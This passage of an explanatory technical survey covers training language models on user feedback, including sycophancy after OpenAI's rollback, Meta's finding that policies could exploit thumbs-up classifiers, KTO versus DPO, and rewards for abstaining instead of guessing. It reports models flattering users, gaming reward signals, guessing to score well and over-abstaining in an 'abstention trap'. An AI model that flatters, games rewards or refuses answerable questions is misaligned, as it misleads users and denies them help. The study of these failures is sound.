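OpenAI's suggestion that changes can be harmless individually but harmful together is at least plausible. Suppose the main reward is 0.2 lower for a flattering answer than for a frank one, and each of two changes adds 0.15 to the flattering answer's reward. With τ = 0.1, training with either change alone multiplies the odds of flattery by 0.61, so a team that tested the changes separately would see flattery decline each time. Training with both multiplies the odds by 2.7.

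The live test was also a poor safeguard against flattery. OpenAI compared versions using measures that included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. If flattery earns approval in training, it will probably earn approval in the test too.

### The case for asking users

Developers have good reasons to want this feedback despite such failures. Hired annotators follow someone else's guidelines, and Han and colleagues argue that their judgments may not match what ordinary users care about. An annotator who checks that a birthday poem rhymes still can't tell whether it suits the user's sister. A user who runs a program may also find a bug that an annotator with ten minutes would miss.

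ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users when OpenAI withdrew the update, and no company could hire enough annotators to cover everything they ask. Reactions also need no extra labelling work, come in every language, and keep up with changes in what people use the chatbot for. After the rollback, OpenAI still considered the signal often useful, saying that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. According to a side experiment at Meta, a reward model may not lose much by learning from reactions to single messages instead of comparisons between pairs.

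But users also have a stake in the answer. The newsletter Interconnects suggests that sycophancy probably arises when the same person writes the prompt and judges the response. Someone who shares a business plan knows better than any annotator what they hoped to hear, which is a reason to trust their judgment of the response's tone but doubt what they think of the plan.

### Cleaning reactions with a few trusted labels

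Carefully checking a small sample of labels can reduce the errors while keeping the scale. *CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) assumes that 5 percent of the labels are trustworthy and uses them to correct the rest. The correction has the same form as the one for faulty automatic checks, (r − F)/J, but it uses separate estimates of H and F for each response. People should judge a response that ignores a clear instruction fairly consistently, but they will disagree about one that offers sympathy instead of practical advice.

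A small network estimates H and F for each response, and the method uses these estimates to correct the labels. It then measures how far the corrected labels are from the trusted ones on similar responses and adjusts the network to reduce that distance. The correction fails unless J is above zero for every response.

On UltraFeedback, a reward model trained on uncorrected labels explained 38 percent of the variation in the true labels. Correcting with a single error rate for all responses raised this to 42 percent, and separate rates raised it to 48 percent. The best competing method reached 47 percent. Pan and colleagues also trained policies on the corrected rewards. On HarmBench, a set of prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, one model's share of safe responses rose from 67 to 79 percent.

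Pan and colleagues added the errors artificially, flipping between 5 and 20 percent of labels when they varied the amount of noise. Hearts are far noisier if silence counts as rejection. With the heart rates of 0.12 and 0.02 percent from the earlier example, users would count as rejecting 99.88 percent of good messages. The corrected reward would be about 1,000 for a heart and −0.2 for silence, so one heart would cancel 5,000 silences. This reward is correct on average, but estimating the average for good messages with a standard error of 0.1 would take about 120,000 of them.

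Someone must also supply the trusted labels. If hired experts do, the correction pulls the reward model towards the experts' standard, which removes part of the reason for asking users.

### When the user says thank you for a failure

If a model keeps learning from misread reactions, the errors can build up. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) had a small model (0.6 billion parameters) do 30 shopping tasks a day in a simulated online shop. Each night, the model trained on the attempts a judge had accepted. When the judge had access to the true outcome, the model's exam score rose from 13 to 62 out of 100 within a week and stayed there. When the model judged its own work, its score reached 55 after one week but fell to 27 after two.

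Kongsilp also tried using a separate model to judge the simulated user's reaction. Some users thanked the agent warmly for trying and then left without buying anything. One version of the judge mistook some of these polite exits for success. Three of the five runs with that version collapsed after the first night, and the agent mostly stopped buying things.

The next version first checked whether the reaction was a clear verdict. If it wasn't, as with silence or thanks for the effort, the agent learned nothing from it.

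| | Earlier reader | Later reader |
|---|---|---|
| Plain acceptances read as approval | 70% | 59% |
| Give-ups and polite complaints read as approval | 15.8% | 1.0% |
| Difference between the two rates | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| Ratio of the two rates | 4.4 | 59 |

If we use these rates for H and F, J hardly improved, but an approval became much better evidence of success. When a model trains only on approved attempts, the reliability of approvals matters most. Four of the five runs with the later reader came close to the true-outcome score for two weeks. The fifth collapsed after learning from a single give-up. The table probably overstates how well the later reader works, because Kongsilp built it after seeing the earlier one fail and included an example almost identical to one of the give-ups in its instructions.

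Even the four good runs had fallen to between 9 and 22 points by day 60. Only 2 to 10 percent of their lessons were failures, but the runs had just two or so lessons a day, compared with 20 when the judge knew the outcome. Kongsilp doesn't know whether having so few lessons caused the decline. Some earlier runs had kept their gains for two weeks with even fewer.

Careful reading cannot help if the user doesn't know the outcome. In a customer-service simulation, customers asked for changes to bookings and orders but couldn't see the company's database. Before any training, the reader found approval after 6 percent of completed airline tasks and 30 percent of failed ones, for a J of −0.24. For retail tasks, it found approval after 50 percent of completed tasks and 6 percent of failed ones. These figures are based on only 34 approvals.

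In 80 percent of the conversations the reader accepted during training, the agent had failed but the customer had thanked it anyway. After 30 days, a 1.7-billion-parameter model's success rate on airline tasks had fallen from 25 to 2 percent, as expected when J is negative. When the model was trained on true outcomes instead, the rate reached 35 percent. However, this also made the model worse at phone-support tasks it had not trained on, perhaps because most of its training examples came from airline tasks.

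Kongsilp recommends learning from a reaction only if the user could check the result. By that rule, a thumbs-up for working code is worth more than one for medical advice. The study used very small models and simulated users, so it gives little idea of whether a large chatbot would decay, or how quickly.

### What the companies did next

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight in how it collects and uses feedback. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and let behaviour problems block a launch, even when user tests look good. In August 2025, OpenAI wrote that it had "changed how we use feedback" and was improving how it measures long-term usefulness. That wording leaves open whether OpenAI still uses thumbs ratings as a reward.

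At Meta, a team working on a different product decided against using reactions as a direct reward. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe the models behind the AI characters that people can chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They trained classifiers to predict a thumbs-up and to predict whether the user would continue the conversation, and found several ways in which a policy could exploit them:

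- Users often gave no thumbs-up to a clarifying question but did give one to the final answer, so the classifier favoured long answers over questions.
- Thumbs-up tended to come at the end of a conversation, where flattery and good wishes are common.
- The ratio of positive to negative reactions differed between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation, so the classifier could score the topic instead of the response.
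- The classifier paid too much attention to how happy the user had seemed earlier in the conversation.

The first two match what Han and colleagues saw with hearts. Nie and colleagues now use the classifiers only to help rank candidate responses, and the best candidates become training examples. Their main reward comes from trained annotators' comparisons. This reduces the pressure to please but doesn't remove it, since Han and colleagues also trained their models by choosing the best of several candidates.

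Version 12 beat the previous release in 70.7 percent of comparisons scored by a reward model, but a measure of engagement among active users fell by 2.9 percent. The team now treats a win rate above 65 percent as a warning sign.

Nie and colleagues' models went live between July 2024 and April 2025, before Han and colleagues published their results. Nie and colleagues' decision therefore doesn't show that the Meta AI team has stopped training on hearts.

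## Learning directly from good and bad labels: Kahneman-Tversky Optimization

Han and colleagues trained a classifier on users' heart reactions, then used its predictions as a reward. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) skips the classifier and trains the policy directly on a stored set of outputs labelled good or bad. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, made the strongest early case that such labels are enough. In their experiments, models trained on these labels did about as well as models trained on comparisons, and sometimes better.

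### Gains, losses and a reference point

The name comes from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory describes how people choose between gambles. In this theory, people judge an outcome by how far it lies above or below a reference point, such as what they already have. They also feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size, a tendency called loss aversion. An outcome z with the reference point z₀ has the value

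- (z − z₀)^α if it is a gain
- −λ(z₀ − z)^α if it is a loss.

In Tversky and Kahneman's experiments with money, the median α was 0.88 and the median λ was 2.25. Losing $100 therefore hurts 2.25 times as much as winning $100 pleases. Someone with these values would risk losing $100 on a coin flip only if they could win at least about $250.

Ethayarajh and colleagues replace the dollars with the change in an answer's probability during training. This is only an analogy, and they write that people almost certainly value text differently from money.

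### DPO, the method for comparisons

The main rival is direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt. It also does without a separate reward model. Turning around the e^(reward/τ) formula for the ideal policy under a KL penalty gives the reward for which a given policy would be the best one:

reward = τ × r + a constant for the prompt, where r = ln(probability now ÷ probability at the start).

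The number r is called the implied reward. It is 0.69 for an answer whose probability has doubled. Nobody knows the constant, but as the survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) explains, it cancels when one answer's reward is subtracted from the other's. DPO then minimises

−ln S(τ × (r of the preferred answer − r of the other)),

where S(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) is the logistic curve. (Papers on DPO and KTO write β for τ.)

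Afanasyev and Iov (2026) warn in *SLIME* that, because this loss depends only on the gap, training can make the preferred answer less likely as long as the other falls further. If the preferred answer drops from 10 to 5 percent and the other from 10 to 1 percent, the loss improves, but 14 points of probability have moved to answers that nobody judged.

### The KTO loss, term by term

A single label comes with no second answer to subtract, so KTO subtracts a reference point r₀. The loss for one output is

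- λ_good × [1 − S(τ(r − r₀))] if its label is good
- λ_bad × [1 − S(τ(r₀ − r))] if its label is bad.

The implied reward r is the same as in DPO. The reference point r₀ is the KL divergence between the current policy and the starting one, which is the average r of the answers the current policy generates. An approved answer counts as a gain only if its r is above that average. Generating new answers to measure r₀ would be slow, so the algorithm pairs each prompt in a batch with the answer to a different prompt and averages r over these mismatched pairs. If this estimate is negative, the algorithm uses zero.

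The reference point measures how far the policy has moved. Despite its name, it does not represent the evaluator's threshold, and it would be the same for a strict evaluator and a lenient one if the policy had moved equally far.

Training also treats r₀ as a fixed number at each step. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) argues that training therefore doesn't exactly minimise the stated loss, so it could in principle fail to converge.

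The logistic curve makes the loss level off, or saturate, at both ends. Each label pushes its output's log-probability up or down with a strength of

λ × τ × S(1 − S),

where S is taken at τ(r − r₀). The push is strongest when r equals r₀. With τ at 0.1, it falls to 42 percent of its maximum when r is 20 away from r₀ in either direction, and to 3 percent when r is 50 away. Long answers can reach such values, because r adds up over the whole text. If each of 200 tokens becomes 10 percent more likely, r is 19. DPO saturates only on pairs that the policy already ranks correctly, and pushes hardest on those it gets badly wrong.

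The last two terms are the weights, which replace the λ of prospect theory. Both are 1 by default, so standard KTO has no loss aversion in its weights. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says that a thumbs-down should have a stronger effect than a thumbs-up in KTO, but it also lists equal weights as the default.

### One approved answer and one rejected answer

Suppose a chatbot has three possible answers to a question about a crashing program, each with a probability of one third. One user approves answer A, another rejects answer B, and nobody judges answer C. At the start of training, r and r₀ are zero and S is 0.5. With τ at 0.1 and both weights at 1, each label's push is 1 × 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025. Raising λ_bad to 2 doubles the push on B.

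The table shows the probabilities after one step with a learning rate of 10, far larger than in real training, so that the changes are visible.

| | Push on A | Push on B | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Equal weights | +0.025 | −0.025 | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Rejection weighted double | +0.025 | −0.05 | 44% | 21% | 35% |

With equal weights, A gains about as much probability as B loses. Doubling the weight of the rejection takes more probability from B, but part of it goes to C, which could be worse than B. A rejection marks a response to avoid but doesn't specify what the policy should write instead.

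### Weights for unequal numbers of labels

If 100 outputs have good labels and 1,000 have bad ones, the bad labels would dominate training. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend choosing weights so that

(λ_good × number of good labels) ÷ (λ_bad × number of bad labels)

lies between 1 and 1.5. In this case, λ_bad could be 1 and λ_good between 10 and 15.

This rule gives good labels at least as much total weight as bad ones, the opposite of loss aversion. The experimental results are consistent with it. On balanced data, giving bad labels twice the weight of good ones cut a model's score on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, from 52.6 to 30.5, while giving good labels twice the weight cut it only to 45.3. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that most benchmarks reward good answers more than they punish bad ones, and that weighting bad labels more heavily may suit tasks such as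 preventing toxic output.

KTO's weights apply to verdicts that have already been given, whereas an evaluator's payoffs influence which verdict they give. An evaluator who expects to be penalized for false approvals will approve less, just as a student who loses marks for wrong answers may leave a question blank.

Suppose a lenient evaluator with a d′ of 2 and a threshold of −1 judges 1,000 outputs, half of them good. The evaluator approves 489 of the good outputs and 250 of the bad ones. With equal weights, the approvals and rejections of bad outputs cancel, so on average training doesn't push bad outputs down. Giving each rejection 2.8 times the weight of an approval makes their total weights about equal across all 1,000 outputs, and training then pushes bad outputs down.

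But the 250 bad outputs labeled good keep that label, and J is still 0.48, compared with 0.68 at a neutral threshold. The weights only rescale and shift the two values a verdict can take. Whatever the weights, showing that good outputs are approved more often than bad ones takes about twice as many labels as it would with a neutral evaluator.

The developer would also need to know that the evaluator was lenient, and can't tell this from the approval rate alone. If an evaluator approves everything, there are no rejections to weight. When Ethayarajh and colleagues trained a model on good labels alone with a small τ, it did about as well as a model trained to imitate the same answers.

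### The experiments

Ethayarajh and colleagues trained seven models from two families, Pythia (1.4 to 12 billion parameters) and Llama (7 to 30 billion). They used GPT-4 to judge whether each model's answers were better than the dataset's reference answers.

When the models were first trained to imitate good answers, KTO was competitive with DPO at every size. Without that first stage, KTO did better on all three Llama models, significantly so at 7 and 30 billion parameters, but there was no significant difference on the Pythia models. DPO without the first stage made answers much longer, and some models generated whole made-up conversations.

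Human evaluators also favoured KTO, preferring its answers to the references in 72.9 percent of 214 comparisons, against 62.1 percent for DPO. With the Zephyr model, switching from DPO to KTO raised the score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 40.0 to 53.5 percent. But KTO scored lower than DPO on TydiQA, a test of question answering in several languages, with 31.2 against 36.5.

To see how few good examples KTO needs, the team discarded up to 90 percent of them while training the 7-billion-parameter Llama model. With λ_good raised to 13.33 to compensate, KTO still did better than DPO trained on the full data.

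The psychology may explain less of this success than the name suggests. An older algorithm with rewards of +1 for good answers and −1 for bad ones also matched DPO on every model except the largest. Still, the shape of KTO's loss matters. Removing the reference point lowered Zephyr's score on BIG-Bench Hard from 52.6 to 49.0, and replacing the S-shaped curve with a straight line lowered it to 6.1.

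### Good and bad labels made from comparisons

The researchers derived all the labels in these experiments from datasets of comparisons, not from thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. They split each pair and labelled the preferred answer good and the other one bad, which they call a naive assumption made for simplicity.

Suppose an easy question has answers of quality 3 and 2, and a hard question has answers of quality −2 and −3.

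| Answer | Label from splitting the pair | Verdict at a threshold of 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Easy question, quality 3 | Good | Approve |
| Easy question, quality 2 | Bad | Approve |
| Hard question, quality −2 | Good | Reject |
| Hard question, quality −3 | Bad | Reject |

Splitting a pair always labels one answer good and the other bad, while real evaluators often give both answers the same label. It also produces equal numbers of good and bad labels however strict the evaluators are, because strictness towards both answers cancels in a comparison. The results therefore show that KTO can learn from comparisons without information about which answers were paired, but not how well it learns when evaluators' thresholds differ or drift.

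Ethayarajh and colleagues tested whether KTO benefits from having both answers in a pair. They kept only one answer per prompt, which removed 72 percent of the training data from OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations.

| Training of Mistral-7B | Wins against reference answers, judged by GPT-4 |
|---|---|
| DPO, all pairs | 60.0% |
| KTO, all answers | 65.2% |
| KTO, one answer per prompt | 63.1% |

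Each figure has a margin of error of nearly four points, so KTO's lead in the last row could be chance. But KTO's performance clearly did not collapse without the pairs. Zephyr scored 50.0 percent on GSM8K after KTO training with one answer per prompt, ten points higher than after DPO training.

This answers only part of the objection. Each remaining label still depends on a comparison with the discarded answer, so the standard changes with each prompt. A fuller test would have people judge single answers and change their threshold partway through. Williams and colleagues also used KTO, and their simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels came from ratings of single conversations, so KTO can at least learn from labels made without pairs.

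### Noisy and conflicting labels

Ethayarajh and colleagues give saturation as one explanation for why KTO would do better than DPO on the same data. If an approved answer has become very unlikely compared with the reference point, its label may be a mistake, and KTO barely updates the policy on it. But correct labels on difficult answers also have little effect, so the policy may fail to learn those answers. Saturation doesn't help either with persuasive wrong answers that evaluators regularly approve, because a policy can learn those easily.

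The other explanation concerns disagreement. Suppose 60 percent of people prefer answer A and 40 percent prefer answer B, and these are the only possible answers. The best policy under DPO has

odds of A to B = (0.6/0.4)^(1/τ) × starting odds.

With τ at 0.1, the first factor is 58. If B started out 100 times as likely as A, it still ends up 1.7 times as likely, although most people prefer A. Under KTO, A is labelled good 60 percent of the time and bad 40 percent, and B the reverse. With equal weights, the net push always favours A.

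The proof works only if good and bad labels have equal weights. If bad labels count double, the net push on A is proportional to 0.6 − 2 × 0.4 = −0.2 and the net push on B to 0.4 − 2 × 0.6 = −0.8, so both answers are pushed down. If B starts with more than 80 percent of the probability, the combined effect makes B even more likely. Developers who use unequal weights to offset unequal numbers of labels therefore can't rely on this guarantee.

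The argument also compares DPO's end point with KTO's direction. DPO also moves towards A at first, but the KL penalty stops it early. KTO with equal weights keeps pushing towards A, though less and less strongly, until A has all the probability, and it would do so even with a majority of 51 percent. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that favouring the majority in this way conflicts with many theories of fairness.

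*KTO: Model Alignment as Prospect Theoretic Optimization* recommends KTO for data that is already binary, especially if the numbers of good and bad labels are unequal. It says DPO should work better for comparisons with little noise or contradiction.

### Later comparisons with rivals

Studies from 2025 and 2026 find that no method is consistently best. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, trained Qwen 2.5 models with the same code and data, changing only the training method.

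| Correct on GSM8K | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.2% | 75.8% |
| Imitating correct solutions | 54.4% | 76.4% |
| DPO | 49.1% | 83.9% |
| KTO | 51.2% | 80.2% |

In a separate test at the smaller size, with five runs per method, none of 19 alternatives significantly outperformed DPO. KTO averaged 50.5 percent and DPO 49.8. On harder maths problems and general reasoning tests, the choice of method changed scores by about half a point.

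Li used the same learning rate for all these methods, which may have put KTO at a disadvantage. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that KTO usually works best at two to ten times DPO's learning rate, and they recommend a default five times the rate Li used.

In *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025) tuned each method, using more than 3,500 training runs with a 2-billion-parameter model. The five methods that consistently did best on summaries and chatbot answers included DPO but not KTO. But their version of DPO collected new comparisons during training, and the model that judged the results was right only about 70 percent of the time.

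KTO's best recent result is in safety. In *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) trained models on prompts about cybercrime and tested them on prompts about violence. When trained without a first stage of imitation, OLMo-3-7B gave safe responses 76.5 percent of the time after KTO and 58.1 percent after DPO.

The same study had mixed results for summarisation, where Llama-3.1-8B was trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on news articles. Without the imitation stage, its summaries beat the reference 41 percent of the time after KTO and 38 percent after DPO. With that stage, the figures were 51 percent for KTO and 58 percent for DPO. Karouzos and colleagues also made KTO's labels by splitting pairs, so their results, like the original ones, don't show how drifting thresholds affect KTO.

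Where the answers come from may matter more than the format of the labels. *Humanline* (Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh, 2025), which shares two authors with the KTO paper, compared training on stored answers with training on answers the current policy had just written. Fresh answers gave win rates 1.3 to 1.6 times as high, for both DPO and KTO. The team closed the gap while still using stored answers by regularly updating the starting policy used to calculate r and by limiting how much each token's probability ratio could count. This worked only if the stored answers were already reasonably likely under the starting model.

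Running a program can show whether it works, so labels for code can come from execution instead of comparisons. *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) builds on KTO's loss to use such labels. If a weak test suite passed faulty code, that code would enter training labeled as good, with the same weight as correct code.

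## Right-or-wrong marking and the decision to guess

Like an evaluator, a policy that can say "I don't know" has a threshold, which is how sure it must be before it answers. The payoffs for right answers, wrong answers and abstentions determine the best threshold.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. The paper attributes such errors partly to how developers mark models. Most benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so "I don't know" scores the same as a wrong date. An answer with probability p of being right scores p points on average, while abstaining always scores 0. Even a random date, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, therefore has a higher expected score than abstaining.

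Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined use right-or-wrong marking. Developers compare and select models by their benchmark scores, so the marking can encourage guessing even if nobody uses it as a training reward. *Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI's plain-language summary of the paper, points out that some real questions are unanswerable. Better models will therefore not remove the incentive to guess.

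The argument proves that guessing is the best response to such marking, but it doesn't measure how many of a real model's false statements come from the marking. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that the analysis names both missing knowledge and the reward for guessing as causes but doesn't separate their effects by experiment.

### The penalty behind a confidence target

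Suppose a wrong answer loses L points and abstaining still scores 0. Answering then earns

p − L(1 − p),

which is positive if the odds of being right, p/(1 − p), are greater than L. To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence of t, the examiner should set

L = t/(1 − t).

This is the same as the evaluator's best threshold when the stakes are L for bad answers and 1 for good ones. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the target and the penalty in each question.

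| Confidence target t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Average score if the model is 60% sure and answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | +0.6 |
| 50% | 1 | +0.2 |
| 75% | 3 | −0.6 |
| 90% | 9 | −3.0 |

(The 2025 preprint gives a penalty of 2 for the 75 percent target, but that penalty would make answering worthwhile above 67 percent.)

An examiner who wants to avoid negative marks can set the same threshold by giving t points for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer. The model then only has to compare p with t.

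*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the journal version, shows how right-or-wrong marking can discourage a useful safeguard. The safeguard had a model answer each question twice and abstain if the answers disagreed. On 4,326 short factual questions, it cut GPT-5's wrong answers from 44 to 14 percent and its right answers from 49 to 42 percent. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the safeguard because of the seven-point loss. But if a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses more than about 0.23, the safeguard raises the score.

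### Three levels instead of two

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) built the same idea into training in *TruthRL*, with a reward of +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. They trained with GRPO, which standardises rewards within a group of answers to the same question.

Suppose a group contains three wrong answers and one "I don't know". If the reward has two levels, +1 for a right answer and −1 for everything else, all four responses get −1. Every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing. With three levels, the rewards are −1, −1, −1 and 0. Their average is −0.75 and their standard deviation is 0.433, so the abstention's advantage is

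(0 + 0.75) ÷ 0.433 = 1.73,

while each wrong answer gets −0.58. The model becomes more likely to abstain on that question.

On this scale, an attempt earns p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average, which is more than the 0 for abstaining if p is above 50 percent. Standardising the rewards does not move this threshold. At 50 percent, right and wrong answers are equally common and their rewards are equally far from zero, so on average their effects on the advantage of abstaining cancel out.

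Wei and colleagues trained two models and tested them on four sets of factual questions, with and without documents retrieved by a search. The table gives the averages for the tests with documents.

| | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B, untrained | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| Llama3.1-8B, two levels | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| Llama3.1-8B, three levels | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |
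| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 38.6% | 46.5% | 14.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, two levels | 47.9% | 50.1% | 2.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, three levels | 37.6% | 14.6% | 47.8% |

The two-level reward nearly eliminated abstention. With the three-level reward, Llama gave 15 percent fewer right answers and 61 percent fewer wrong ones than with the two-level reward. Wei and colleagues' main measure is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones. This equals the average three-level reward, so it favours their method. But for both models, the method also scores higher with a much smaller penalty for wrong answers, as long as the penalty is more than about 0.3 times the credit for a right answer.

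### When abstaining takes over

In the group of three wrong answers and one abstention, the abstention's advantage is 1.73 for any abstention reward above −1. With a reward of −0.95, abstaining earns only 0.05 more than a wrong answer, but dividing by the standard deviation still gives it an advantage of 1.73.

Dividing by the standard deviation can move the policy's threshold for answering away from where the payoffs should put it. If abstaining earns −0.5, answering should be worthwhile above 25 percent confidence. But in groups with three attempts and one abstention, the abstention's advantage, averaged over all possible outcomes, is zero at 40 percent. If abstaining earns +0.5, the break-even point is 60 percent instead of 75. Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation, would keep both thresholds where the developer intended.

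Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *KARL* that fixed three-level rewards can make a model far too cautious. Early in training, most of the groups of responses that affected abstention contained only wrong answers and abstentions, and in these groups abstaining always earns the higher reward. The model may then abstain on nearly everything before it learns to answer more questions correctly. Once every response in a group is an abstention, all the rewards are equal and learning stops. Gao and colleagues call this the "abstention trap".

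The reward is +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. Abstaining earns −1 if any answer in the group is right, and +1 if none is. The first stage of training uses this reward for part of the data and plain right-or-wrong marking for the rest. The second stage uses this reward for all the data.

| Llama3.1-8B on NaturalQuestions | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 38.7% | 55.3% | 6.0% |
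| Two levels | 56.3% | 43.7% | 0% |
| Three fixed levels | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% |
| KARL | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% |

KARL gives 7.8 points more right answers than fixed levels and 5.2 points more wrong ones, so it is the better choice unless a wrong answer does more than 1.5 times as much harm as a right one does good. Part of the difference comes from KARL's lower threshold for answering. If seven other responses in the group attempt the question, each with probability p of being right, the chance that they all fail is (1 − p)⁷. Before standardisation, abstaining then has the higher expected reward only if p is below about 20 percent. But the threshold rises as the others abstain more, and if they all abstain, abstaining always has the higher expected reward. The rewards alone therefore don't rule out the trap of always abstaining, which may be why the first stage is needed.

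The trap seems to be more serious in some set-ups than in others. When Wei and colleagues tested Llama on NaturalQuestions without documents, it abstained 25 percent of the time after three-level training, less than half as often as in Gao and colleagues' version.

A simpler remedy is to change the reward for abstaining. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tried several abstention rewards on medical exam questions with four options, keeping +1 for right answers and −1 for wrong ones. If abstaining earns r, answering has the higher expected reward only when the model's chance of being right is above (1 + r)/2.

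| Reward for abstaining | Answering pays above | Granite 2B: right, wrong, abstained | Qwen3 4B: right, wrong, abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49%, 51%, 0% | 61%, 39%, 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46%, 46%, 7% | 60%, 33%, 7% |
| 0 | 50% | 15%, 6%, 78% | 56%, 27%, 16% |
| +0.3 | 65% | 0%, 0%, 100% | 48%, 10%, 41% |

Neither model abstained at −0.5, which fits the payoffs, because even a random pick from four options is right 25 percent of the time. How much each model knew explains much of the remaining results. Before training, Granite got 47 percent right when it had to answer every question. If it could not tell which answers it knew, it should stop answering once the threshold passed 47 percent. Qwen got 67.5 percent right, so its average answer was still worth giving at the highest threshold in the table.

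However, the payoffs didn't justify Granite abstaining from every question at +0.3. At a reward of 0, it still answered about a fifth of the questions and got 71 percent of those right, so it would have scored higher at +0.3 if it had kept answering them. This looks like the abstention trap, although the test had only about 100 questions.

On open-ended maths problems, Granite had the opposite difficulty. It almost never said "I don't know" before training, and GRPO can only reinforce responses that the model produces. With an abstention reward of −0.25, it ended with 66 percent right, 34 percent wrong and no abstentions. Jha and colleagues then tried first teaching it to abstain on a random 30 percent of medical questions. After training with an abstention reward of −0.5, it abstained on 39 percent of the maths problems. But compared with the model that never abstained, its share of right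 answers fell by 31 percentage points, while its share of wrong answers fell by only 8.

### Scoring stated confidence

A model could instead answer every question and state its confidence, q. The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, is the squared difference between that confidence and the outcome. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) subtracts it from the usual right-or-wrong reward:

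reward = y − (y − q)²,

where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Averaged over the two outcomes, this reward is highest when q equals the true probability p, and its value there is p². A model that is right 70 percent of the time earns 0.49 on average by saying so, 0.40 by claiming certainty and 0.33 by claiming only 30 percent.

The first y rewards the model for finding better answers as well as for stating its confidence honestly, because the expected reward for an honest statement is p², which rises with p. Without that y, a model could get the best possible score by writing nonsense and stating 0 percent confidence.

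This reward is closely related to confidence targets. Suppose an examiner receives an answer with confidence q, then draws a target t at random between 0 and 1. If q is below t, the answer scores 0. Otherwise, it scores 1 − t if it is right and −t if it is wrong, the same proportions as a reward of 1 and a penalty of t/(1 − t). The average score over all values of t is exactly half of the reward above. TruthRL therefore trains for a single threshold of 50 percent, while this reward trains for every threshold at once. The user can then choose a threshold, perhaps 90 percent for a drug dose and 20 percent for a crossword clue.

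It also avoids the difficulty Granite had with the maths problems. Suppose a group contains four wrong answers, three with 90 percent confidence and one with 10 percent. The first three each get a reward of −0.81, and the fourth gets −0.01. The least confident answer therefore gets an advantage of 1.73, even though the model didn't abstain in any of the four.

However, stated confidence reads less naturally. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a model saying it is 1/365 certain of a birthday. A biography with forty facts might need forty such numbers, and readers would still have to decide how to act on them.

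### Payoffs stated in the prompt

Even if a model can estimate its own confidence, telling it the payoffs may not be enough to make it abstain at the right times. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models by stating penalties between 0.1 and 100 for wrong answers. At a penalty of 100, a model should abstain unless it is more than 99 percent sure. The models still answered almost everything, including very hard exam questions that they mostly got wrong. Explicitly telling them to base the decision on their confidence made hardly any difference.

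Wang and colleagues then decided for the models whether to answer or abstain, by applying the penalty rule to each model's stated confidence. On the hard exam with penalties of 10 or more, this raised GPT-5-mini's average score, scaled by the penalty, from −0.54 to −0.09. The other nine models' scores also improved, but all ten still scored below zero, the score for always abstaining, because they overstated their confidence. GPT-4.1-mini's stated confidence averaged 91 percent and was off by an average of 84 percentage points.

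In a 2026 experiment, Kalai and colleagues told four leading models that abstaining would earn partial credit, and the models abstained more as the credit rose. When the payoffs were equivalent to a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, stating them raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models still answered so often that they would have scored higher by never answering.

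Models may respond more strongly to a reward for abstaining than to a penalty for being wrong. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) varied both in prompts that asked GPT-5 mini about obscure facts. Whenever it abstained, they then made it guess, which showed whether the answer it had withheld was right.

These forced guesses make it possible to calculate the model's d′ and c. If giving an answer counts as approving it, H is the share of its right answers that the model gives, and F is the share of its wrong answers that it gives.

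| Stated payoffs: right, wrong, abstain | Answering pays above | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1, −1, +0.4 | 70% | 90% | 52% | 1.23 | −0.66 |
| +100, −1, +0.4 | 1.4% | 94% | 60% | 1.32 | −0.91 |
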